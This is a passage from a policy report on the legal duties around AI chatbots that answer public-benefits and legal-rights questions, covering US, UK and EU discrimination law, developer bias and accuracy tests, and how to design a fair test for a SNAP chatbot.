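Some state laws fill this gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits state and local government from using methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour, national origin or gender, and lets individuals sue. California has a similar law for programmes that receive state money. The dialect case would therefore be much stronger against an Illinois state agency than against one in a state without such a law.

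### Answers in Spanish

In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled for about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco who did not speak English and got no extra help to learn it. The Court held, without considering whether anyone intended to discriminate, that the school district had violated Title VI. It has since rejected the reading that the statute itself prohibits unintentional discrimination, so *Lau* is now weak support for a claim by someone who gets a worse answer in Spanish.

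Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 under which agencies had advised recipients of federal funds on serving people with limited English. In November 2026 the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven more guidance documents, including some on students learning English, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

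Rules for particular benefits provide firmer protection because they apply without proof of discrimination. If about 100 low-income households in a SNAP office's area speak the same language other than English, the office must generally provide application materials in that language and bilingual staff or interpreters. Medicaid agencies must offer free language help to applicants and to anyone else who asks for information.

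HHS rules from 2024 go further for health programmes, including Medicaid. If an agency uses machine translation for text that is critical to someone's rights or benefits, a qualified human translator must review the translation. This requirement seems to cover a chatbot that answers in English and then translates its reply, which would make live answers in Spanish impractical. It arguably doesn't cover a chatbot that writes directly in Spanish, because nothing is translated, although the answers could be just as wrong. In June 2026 HHS announced that the rules' core protections remained in effect after a court had struck down part of them.

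### Why a general chatbot mostly escapes

Most of these laws apply to governments or to organisations that receive federal aid. Selling subscriptions does not make OpenAI a recipient, and neither does an ordinary government contract to buy its services. The federal law on public accommodations lists hotels, restaurants and theatres, and it probably does not cover chatbots.

The main exception is section 1981, a federal statute from 1866 that gives people of every race the same right to make and enjoy contracts. It applies to private companies, and someone who uses ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI. But it covers only intentional discrimination and does not cover sex discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court also required plaintiffs to show that they would not have suffered their loss had they been of another race.

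State law can be broader. California's Unruh Act applies to all business establishments, including online ones, and prohibits discrimination based on primary language as well as race and sex. But it generally covers only intentional discrimination, and it does not require businesses to offer services in other languages. A company whose chatbot works less well in Spanish would probably not violate it.

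As a result, a state agency that licenses a model and puts it on its website has to comply with Title VI and disability law, while the company that sells the same model directly to the public has few comparable duties.

### The Equality Act

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", so it covers a free chatbot from a private company as well as a government one. The provider may not discriminate by refusing the service, offering it on worse terms or subjecting the user to "any other detriment". Providing a service of lower quality than usual counts as a refusal.

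The Act protects race, sex, disability, age and religion, among other characteristics. This is broader than Title VI, which matters for chatbots because Kearney and colleagues found that both models they tested were particularly sensitive to users' age and religion. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, according to the *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020).

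Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, to help those on low incomes. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination. By analogy, a chatbot that gives a worse answer because a user mentions being Black probably discriminates directly, even if nobody at the company intended it. Applying the principle to a model's shifting probabilities rather than a fixed rule would be new.

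Under the Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination requires a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group, and the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. Using a chatbot to answer benefits questions could be such a practice.

| Case | US agency with federal money | General chatbot in the US | Provider in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states their race | Unlawful if intentional | Possibly unlawful under section 1981, if intentional | Probably direct discrimination |
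| User writes in a dialect | Private claims only under some state laws | Mostly lawful | Indirect discrimination unless justified |
| Answers are worse in Spanish | Language rules for each programme | Mostly lawful | Indirect discrimination unless justified |

A British provider could more easily justify giving weaker answers in Spanish if it warned users and offered another source of help. Public bodies in Wales, however, have separate duties to treat Welsh no less favourably than English.

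EU law also covers private providers. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in social protection, housing and services available to the public.

### The duty to check for bias

The public sector equality duty also requires British public bodies to have "due regard", in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided what this means for software that might be biased.

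South Wales Police ran a trial of facial recognition in public places, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged it in court. The lower court rejected his claim partly because he had no evidence that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking information they should consider. It requires them to take reasonable steps to find out what they don't know.

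The force said that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court answered that people make mistakes too, and that a human check did not show whether the software was biased. A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. Many of the women's false alerts involved only two faces on the watchlist. The percentages could not establish whether the software was biased, because the force had deleted the data on people who passed without an alert and didn't know how many women and men the cameras had scanned. An agency has the same problem if it counts complaints about its chatbot by group without knowing how many people in each group used it.

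The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court found this understandable but no excuse, since a public body cannot delegate its duty to a supplier. The duty applied even though the project was a trial.

General public law comes closest to requiring a bias test in *Bridges*, where the English court held that the police broke the law by not investigating possible bias. The government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit expected the ruling to affect public bodies' use of algorithms generally (*Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms*, 2020). The public sector equality duty applies to giving information as well as to formal decisions, so a benefits department that launched a chatbot without checking for unequal answers would be vulnerable to the same challenge. The US Justice Department, by contrast, objects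 that disparate-impact rules force recipients of federal funding to investigate.

The judgment sets no method or pass mark, and a public body that has properly considered the evidence can decide how much weight to give it. The court only declared that the force had broken the law. A user who loses benefits cannot claim compensation for a breach of this duty and would have to bring an ordinary discrimination claim instead.

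### What one user would have to prove

Suppose a Black mother asks a state agency's chatbot whether her family qualifies for SNAP, and it wrongly answers no. She can show the answer was wrong by comparing it with the rules. To win a discrimination case, she would also have to show that someone outside her group would have gotten a better answer, that the law covers the reason for the difference, and that she would have applied if the chatbot had answered correctly.

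The hardest part of proving that a chatbot discriminated is comparing how it treats different people. Someone turned down for a job may find out who was hired, but chatbot users never see one another's answers, and a user can't see what the chatbot would have told her if she were white. The same model can also answer the same person differently each time, so two screenshots with different answers would be weak evidence of discrimination.

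She could run a matched-prompt test on her question. Housing campaigners have long used a similar method, sending Black and white testers to ask about the same flat, and testing a chatbot is far cheaper. But the agency may have updated the model since, and the results would only show how the chatbot generally tends to answer, not what happened in her conversation.

How far a tendency helps depends on its size. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot wrongly turned away 7% of Group B and 3% of Group A. If belonging to Group B never helps anyone get a correct answer, the share of that group's false "no"s that its members would otherwise have avoided is:

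(7 − 3) / 7 = 57%

A member of Group B who got a false "no" could then argue that group membership was more likely than not the cause. If the rate for Group A were 5%, the share would fall to 29%, and the argument would fail. On this reasoning, statistics alone prove an individual's case only if one group's error rate is more than double the other's. Even then, US federal law would usually require proof that the agency intended the difference.

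The agency or its supplier holds the conversation logs but may not know users' race. A US plaintiff normally gets these records only after persuading a judge that the claim is plausible, which is difficult without them. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how courts should divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected. Under *Bridges*, the government must take the first step, but only for the public sector equality duty.

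European law makes individual claims somewhat easier. Under the Equality Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the provider must show that it did not discriminate. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority-ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white ones, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, which helps when the practice is a language model that even its developer cannot fully explain. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a national court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

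### Whether a small gap is an injury

Sceptics can reasonably object that small average differences between groups are not legal injuries, since each user receives a particular answer and most would get the same one whatever their group. The direction of the gap also depends on how a researcher signals identity. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each signal changed a model's answers compared with giving no signal. When the type of signal was the same, the changes for Black and white users were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). When race was the same but the type of signal differed, the correlation was much weaker (0.66). It is difficult to argue that a model disadvantages people because of their race if the effect changes direction when they give a name instead of stating their race.

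US courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 people whose reports the bureau had not sent to any business could not claim damages over those reports. Someone who applies for a benefit even though a chatbot wrongly said they were ineligible would face a similar objection.

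The objection is weaker for disparate treatment. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a retired man challenged a Social Security rule that favoured women. The Supreme Court let him sue because unequal treatment was itself an injury, even if winning might not have brought him any money. A user who could prove that a government chatbot deliberately gave worse answers to people of their race would not have to show that the answers were much worse.

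Whether a gap counts as small also depends on the measure. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the invented example, 93% of Group B and 97% of Group A get a correct "yes". The ratio is 0.96, well above four fifths. But Group B gets a false "no", the error that costs people money, more than twice as often as Group A.

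The sceptics are probably right about individual claims for damages, at least for the gaps that experiments have found so far. The total harm can still be large. If 500,000 eligible people in Group B used the chatbot, a gap of two percentage points would mean 10,000 additional false "no"s. If Group A's error rate were 5%, none of those 10,000 people could use the statistics to show that their false "no" was one of the additional ones.

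## What developers and agencies test

AI developers publish bias tests when they release a model, but these tests mostly measure political slant and stereotypes. The most detailed tests of answers about public services come from outside the big developers, and they give only a combined accuracy figure for all users.

### Bias tests in system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic's card from June 2026 lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and election integrity. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, from mid-2026, reports one bias test, which checks whether a user's name changes the reply. The GPT-5.5 card from April lists the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has main chapters on health and hallucinations but none on bias, though OpenAI may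 still run the test. None of these bias tests is designed to check answers about benefits or the rights of tenants and workers.

Political tests have attracted the most attention, and companies that want US federal contracts have to measure political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). All five models are now old. OpenAI tested GPT-5 itself and reported a 30% drop in political bias, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, but acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of it.

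### How BBQ works

BBQ, which researchers at New York University published in 2022, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it reads a short story about two people. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart. When asked who was uncomfortable using the phone, the model can pick the grandfather, the grandson or an answer meaning that nobody can tell.

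Each item has two versions. The first gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The second adds a sentence that settles the question, for example by describing the grandson's trouble with the app. A model that relies on the stereotype that old people struggle with technology will pick the grandfather both times.

For the version without a clue, the bias score is:

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of guesses that match the stereotype − 1)

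If a model correctly declines to guess 95% of the time and 80% of its guesses match the stereotype, its score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%. A model that rarely guesses scores close to zero even if nearly all its guesses are stereotyped. This makes the score of little use to a developer testing benefits questions, where the user needs an answer.

A more basic limitation is that BBQ's stories are about other people and give the model no information about the user. A model with a perfect score could therefore still tell women less often than men that they qualify for a benefit.

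### How OpenAI's name test works

OpenAI's first-person fairness test varies the user's identity. The user gives a name in a greeting, such as Ashley or Brian, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, compares the replies to male and female names and rates whether they differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. OpenAI found that these ratings were consistent with people's ratings.

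When OpenAI introduced the method in 2024, one of its examples was a request for five simple projects for "ECE". The model interpreted "ECE" as early childhood education when the user's name was Jessica and as electrical and computer engineering when it was William.

The GPT-5.6 version uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased replies to them. The company considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate how often bias occurs in normal use. If 2% of the test replies showed a harmful difference, the published figure would be 0.2%. This may be a fair estimate for the average conversation, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for questions about eviction or food assistance.

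The test compares only male and female names. It does not cover dialect, age or disability, and Tonneau and colleagues found that different signs of identity can produce conflicting results for the same model. It also measures stereotyping, not accuracy. If the model politely told Ashley she didn't qualify for SNAP and told Brian he did, the rater might see no stereotype in either reply.

### Accuracy tests by developers

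The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of factual accuracy based on anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error.

Real conversations are a good source of test questions, but users can report only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains too few cases where the chatbot wrongly answered "no".

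OpenAI tests health answers much more thoroughly. The same card gives scores on four versions of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed marking criteria. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, after an adjustment that stops models from gaining points just by writing more. These tests show that a developer can examine a high-stakes subject in depth when it chooses to, but the card has no similar chapter on law or benefits.

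### 22,066 questions from GOV.UK

The largest accuracy test for government services is CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of 22,066 questions and reference answers. Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the British government's website, and had a language model write questions and answers from them. The questions imitate requests for advice on forums such as Reddit so that they sound natural. They cover 16 subject areas, including benefits.

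They tested 11 models on part of the set, using 7,355 questions for most and a sample of 500 for four of OpenAI's models. Software first set aside any reply that declined to answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each remaining reply into individual claims and judged whether the reference answer supported each one.

The score combines precision, the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a reference answer contains five facts and a reply makes eight claims, four of them supported. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and recall is 4/5 = 0.8. The score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

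2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.62

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but each model's scores varied widely from answer to answer, which Majithia and colleagues consider a serious barrier to trust. GPT-5.2, for example, had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81. The published spread implies that at least three quarters of its answers scored above 0.85, while the worst quarter averaged less than 0.5. Someone who tried it on a few questions could easily conclude that it was reliable.

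The models almost never declined to answer. Their refusal rates ran from 0% to 1.4%, and the software wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary replies as refusals, so only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above zero. Every question has an answer on GOV.UK, so an ideal model would not need to decline any, but these models also gave wrong answers when they could have declined. Asking for shorter replies may not help. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored slightly lower.

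The scoring has weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies averaged almost 17 more claims than the reference answers. If a reference has ten facts and none of the 17 extra claims counts as supported, the highest possible score is about 0.54. The model's average score was much higher, so most of the extra claims must have been counted as supported. Either the replies repeated themselves a lot or the small judge model marked too many claims as supported, although its verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of 100 outputs.

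Every claim also counts equally, so a reply that explains nine steps of an application correctly but gets the eligibility limit wrong can score about 0.9, even though the mistake might stop the person from applying.

Each question in the benchmark comes with an imaginary asker of a certain age, education, income and region, but Majithia and colleagues do not report scores for these groups, which could have revealed unequal answers. A gap between groups would still be hard to interpret, because the imaginary askers do not all ask the same questions. One group's scores might be lower because its circumstances involve harder rules, not because the models react to who is asking.

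### 240 conversations about finding help

People rarely put everything a chatbot needs to know into one question. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the right service for someone over a whole conversation. The test used 3,971 services from Indiana's 211 directory, which lists local help with needs such as food, housing and utility bills.

Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the person seeking help. Its hidden profile might specify a county, free times, available documents and a need such as help with an electricity bill. The model being tested had up to eight turns to ask questions, search the directory and then recommend a service. Only one service in the directory fitted each need.

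The best of the seven models, Qwen3.7-Max, recommended exactly the right services in 67.5% of the 240 conversations. With so few conversations, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so Qwen3.7-Max's lead over GPT-5.4, which scored 64.2%, may be due to chance. The scoring was strict, because a service that met every requirement but one counted as a failure.

The models were much worse at recording what the person needed. GPT-5.4 did best, but its searches matched the person's full requirements in only 38.8% of conversations. Models therefore often found the right service while missing some of the person's requirements. This matters because the missed detail could be a required document or an eligibility condition.

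Two situations caused the most trouble. In half of the conversations, no service matched the person's first preference, and the model had to ask whether they could be flexible. Qwen3.7-Max's success rate fell from 82.5% to 52.5% in these cases. In other conversations, the person said something contradictory, such as being both free and not free on Thursday morning, and would clear it up if asked. No model recommended the right services in more than half of those conversations, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in only 10%.

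Li and colleagues varied people's behavior but not their demographic group. Their results still suggest how a group could get worse answers even if the model isn't told who belongs to it. GPT-5.4 succeeded with 81% of people who answered clearly and 67% of those who rambled. If people in a crisis, or those less used to computers, tend to give less orderly answers, they will get worse recommendations. Nobody has tested whether real users differ in this way.

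### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

Many eligibility rules have exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions. A hypothetical benefit might require a year's residence in the state but exempt veterans, except those who were dishonourably discharged. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested whether models can follow such rules when given the full text. All three work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine they propose as an alternative.

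Their 225 test cases cover two British immigration requirements, a made-up law on certifying spacecraft crews and equipment, and a made-up construction insurance policy. None concerns benefits, but the logic is similar. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. In the other seven, it answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes." The researchers repeated each of the seven ten times, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong.

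Every mistake the models made in the March tests was a false "no". According to Simpson and colleagues, models sometimes saw that the applicant failed the main requirement but did not properly consider the other ways to qualify. At other times they considered the exceptions but combined them in the wrong order. Models did much better on simpler rules. Leading models made no mistakes on 43 cases about the English language requirement, which offers several routes but no deeply nested exceptions.

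Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to check each exemption separately reduced its false "no"s from seven to four but raised its false "yes"es from zero to 20. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A developer who counted only false "no"s would have considered the new instructions an improvement.

When the researchers repeated the tests in April, many of the errors were gone, although the models' names and version numbers were the same. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft cases fell from 10% to 1.5%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%, but that is a difference of two answers out of 58 and could be chance. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, because the model had previously failed the same cases 70 times in a row. The company may have updated the model or changed a setting, such as how long it reasons before replying. Either way, an agency that tested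 the model in March would have had an outdated error rate by April, and a later change could make the error rate worse.

Simpson and colleagues propose a rule engine that uses language models only to translate a law into computer code, which experts then check. A solver, a program that works out logically whether conditions hold, applies the code to each case. The same facts always produce the same answer. Researchers had already encoded much of the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986.

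The engine got all 225 cases right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answers came from the same formal rules that the engine runs. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks, and the engine was significantly more accurate than three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points over Anthropic's. Aethis is now trying the engine with UK immigration solicitors, who still make the decisions.

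For benefits, such an engine would remove one source of unequal answers, because it would treat two people with the same recorded facts identically, whatever their names or dialects. But if a chatbot collects those facts, it can miss a disability or misunderstand a contradictory reply, as the models in the Indiana conversations often did. The engine would then apply the rules correctly to wrong or incomplete facts.

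### What public bodies publish

Public bodies have released some results for their own tools, usually as overall figures. In late 2023, the UK's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from the government's website, with 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% found its answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the agency found a few hallucinations and concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A second trial in late 2024 was open to up to 15,000 business users.

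The service deserves credit for publishing the bad news along with the good. The satisfaction figures are weak evidence of accuracy, since a person can be satisfied with a wrong answer. They also aren't broken down by user group.

The accuracy figures for the Canadian tax agency's chatbots are also overall rates. Much of the public evidence about the accuracy of the US Social Security Administration's phone bot comes from AARP's test calls and former officials.

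The most rigorous evaluation of an AI tool inside a benefits agency is a randomised trial in Colorado by Stanford researchers. It found that the tool did not improve the work of staff who decide unemployment claims. The tool drafted questions for officials, so the results don't show how accurately a chatbot answers claimants or whether it serves different groups equally well.

The caseworker experiment in Los Angeles varied the client's age and gender in some questions, but it measured the caseworkers' accuracy, not the accuracy of a chatbot answering clients directly.

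## Which rules require testing, and what an adequate test would be

Most laws that apply to chatbots penalise bad results but do not require anyone to look for them in advance. However, the EU's AI Act and a memo from the White House budget office require tests of some AI systems that affect access to public benefits. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required something similar, but replaced it before it took effect. The drafters of all these rules had official decisions in mind, so it is doubtful how far the rules cover a chatbot that tells a parent the family probably qualifies for food assistance.

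### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by purpose. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, cut or reclaim these. Another covers systems meant to help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case.

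The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, check its data for bias and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no pass mark. An organisation that turns a general model into a high-risk system becomes the provider, so a benefits agency that built an eligibility checker on an OpenAI model would be responsible for the testing.

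These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the entries on benefits and justice, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind a chatbot would probably count as a significant change. The 2024 text, however, required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

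### Whether "you probably qualify" is an evaluation

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are the best indication of how regulators will read the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out.

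Under the draft, a system that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk, even if the authority never uses it to grant or refuse anything and the person hasn't applied. One of the high-risk examples is a tool that checks whether people are eligible for health screening before inviting them. On this reading, a government chatbot that asks about income and household size and then replies "you probably qualify" is also high-risk.

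By contrast, in another example, a tool that matches people with suitable support services and fills in application forms falls outside the entry because its purpose is to deliver services, not to evaluate eligibility. In its guidance on credit scoring, the European Commission also excludes tools that help people with an application form, even if they give feedback on how particular answers may affect the chance of approval. A benefits chatbot that someone consults before applying does much the same thing.

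The case for including the chatbot is stronger, because the draft lists false findings of ineligibility among the dangers that justify the entry. But an agency could probably avoid the duties by having its chatbot explain the rules without asking for personal details. That would make the chatbot's answers less useful to people whose eligibility depends on an exception.

The entry does not cover a general chatbot when members of the public use it for themselves, because no public authority is using it. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk under the draft, while one that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt. Nava's assistant serves non-profit staff who help people apply but do not decide on their applications, so in Europe it would probably be exempt unless the non-profit acted for the authority.

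The Act requires even less testing of chatbots that answer legal questions. Its entry on justice does not cover chatbots on court websites that explain procedures, deadlines and remedies, or tools used by litigants and their lawyers. Under this entry, a court could therefore launch a chatbot that gives tenants the wrong deadline without having to test it first.

The July regulation makes voluntary bias tests easier. It lets providers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it "does not create any obligation" to look for it. They may use such data only if other data, including invented data, would not be effective, so a matched-prompt test with made-up users should come first.

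### The White House memo on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as someone's access to critical government services (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the safeguards include testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply.

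Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied with the memo. They can grant waivers, which they must track, report and disclose, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memo appears to remain in force.

The Social Security phone bot shows how uncertain the definition is. If the bot wrongly told Mrs. Smith, the widow in the agency's example, to wait until she was 62, the agency could argue that it had made no decision and that the bot had only given information. But the definition does not specify whose decision counts, and Mrs. Smith's own decision to wait would cost her two years of benefits. Each agency classifies its own systems, so those that prefer the narrower reading are likely to use it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that governance is becoming fragmented and that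 the people AI affects most are unevenly protected.

The memo binds only federal agencies. A state's SNAP chatbot is outside it, although the federal government pays for the food benefits.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to companies as well as public services. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

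Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's access to certain services, including public benefits. The people affected must get notice and, after an unfavourable decision, an explanation within 30 days. They can ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

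Most general chatbots will be exempt. The law does not cover technology that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A benefits chatbot that failed any of these conditions would be covered only if its answers influenced a decision about the user. If it wrongly told someone they didn't qualify and they never applied, that probably would not count, because the agency would have made no decision about them.

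One part of the law would nevertheless help testers. Developers of covered systems must tell the organisations that use them, within a reasonable time, about updates likely to affect performance, which would help an agency know when to retest. Developers must also keep records of versions and changes for at least three years.

### What general law might already require

No AI-specific rule clearly orders an American agency to test a benefits chatbot that only answers questions. Ho and colleagues argue that older law already requires testing. They say an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it is probably violating due process and government purchasing rules, and is probably also acting arbitrarily, which would allow courts to overturn its action. If courts accepted this argument, agencies would need test results before launch, and whether "you probably qualify" counts as a decision would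 matter less.

They also cite the Internal Revenue Service as a precedent. It has long evaluated its telephone help line, including the automated assistance it added over the years. Phone lines and chatbots both answer the public's questions about complicated rules, so this example counters the claim that such testing is impractical.

The other legal duties do not specify a test, but each implies certain evidence.

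| Duty | Evidence that would show it was met | Nearest existing test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful claims | Accuracy on the kind of questions the advertising covers, measured before the company makes the claim | CitizenQuery-UK, on British government services | A US equivalent, with more weight on errors that cost people money |
| Careful answers | A record of faults that the provider looked for, found and fixed, starting with the most harmful | OpenAI's test on conversations in which users reported errors | Errors that users do not notice |
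| Correct official guidance | Answers that match the rules in force that day, including exceptions | The CalFresh questions of Gosciak and colleagues | Other states and programmes, and questions in the public's own words |
| Equal treatment | The rate of false "no"s for each group, with several signs of identity | Matched-prompt tests, such as that of Tonneau and colleagues | Correct answers to compare the replies with |
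| Usable notice of limits | Users who get a wrong "no" still apply or check it | GOV.UK Chat's trials, which noted how users viewed the risk of errors | A measure of what users do next |

A provider can meet one duty and fail another. For example, it can advertise its chatbot's accuracy truthfully even though all the errors affect one group. Testers can gather the evidence for the first four duties together if they record, for every reply, the correct answer, the signs of identity and the type of error. Evidence for the last duty requires an experiment with people.

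### A test for a SNAP chatbot

The caseworker benchmark is a good place to start because SNAP auditors checked its answers. Each question comes with a card listing the client's details, such as age and disability. In 25 of the 770 questions, the correct answer depends on those details. For example, only elderly or disabled clients can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Such questions belong in the accuracy test but not in a comparison that varies those details.

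The questions would need to be rewritten for the public. They ask what a caseworker should tell a client, while the parent in the SNAP example might type, "i make 2400 a month and have 2 kids, can i get food stamps". That message leaves out housing costs, which affect the benefit amount. The chatbot should ask about them, so the answer key has to list such missing facts.

Testers should let the chatbot reply in its own words. Graders who cannot see the signs of the user's identity then sort each reply into one of four types: correct, false "no", false "yes" or no usable answer. They need a rule for replies such as "your income may be too high", which can discourage someone as much as a plain "no". A sensible rule is to count a reply as a false "no" if an ordinary reader would conclude that applying is pointless. A language model can do most of the sorting if people check a random sample of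 its results.

The test needs several signals of identity, because different signals can lead to conflicting conclusions. The correlations that Tonneau and colleagues calculated between the signals' effects can help testers choose. The effects of names from three different lists correlated at about 0.99, so a tester with a small budget could use one list and lose almost nothing. Names and direct statements of race correlated at about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with the other signals at about 0.7, but dialect did so at only about 0.49, so a tester would learn little about dialect from the other signals.

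The test should also ask the chatbot each question several times without any sign of the user's identity. These replies will differ somewhat by chance, and a difference between groups means little unless it is larger than this chance variation.

An agency should run the full test before launch and after every change to the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. SNAP's income limits and benefit amounts change each October, so the answer key must be updated then too. Between full tests, running a small fixed set of questions every week could reveal an unannounced model update. Gosciak and colleagues plan to publish their whole benchmark, which will help agencies but also let developers train models on it. Testers therefore need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

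To test a notice, researchers could give volunteers an invented family's details and a chatbot answer that wrongly says the family doesn't qualify. Half would see a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and the other half a message that only the agency can decide and that they can still apply. In the earlier illustration, 40% of people wrongly told they didn't qualify gave up. If the second message reduced that to 30%, about 350 volunteers in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Volunteers with nothing at stake may behave differently from families who need food, so an agency should also check how many real users go on to the application form.

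### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a chatbot wrongly turns away 3% of eligible people in one group and 5% in another. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of questions they need for each group is about:

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

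The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the two chosen levels of risk. The expression in the first brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The size of the gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a difference between 3% and 7% takes about 460 questions per group, while detecting one between 3% and 4% takes about 5,300.

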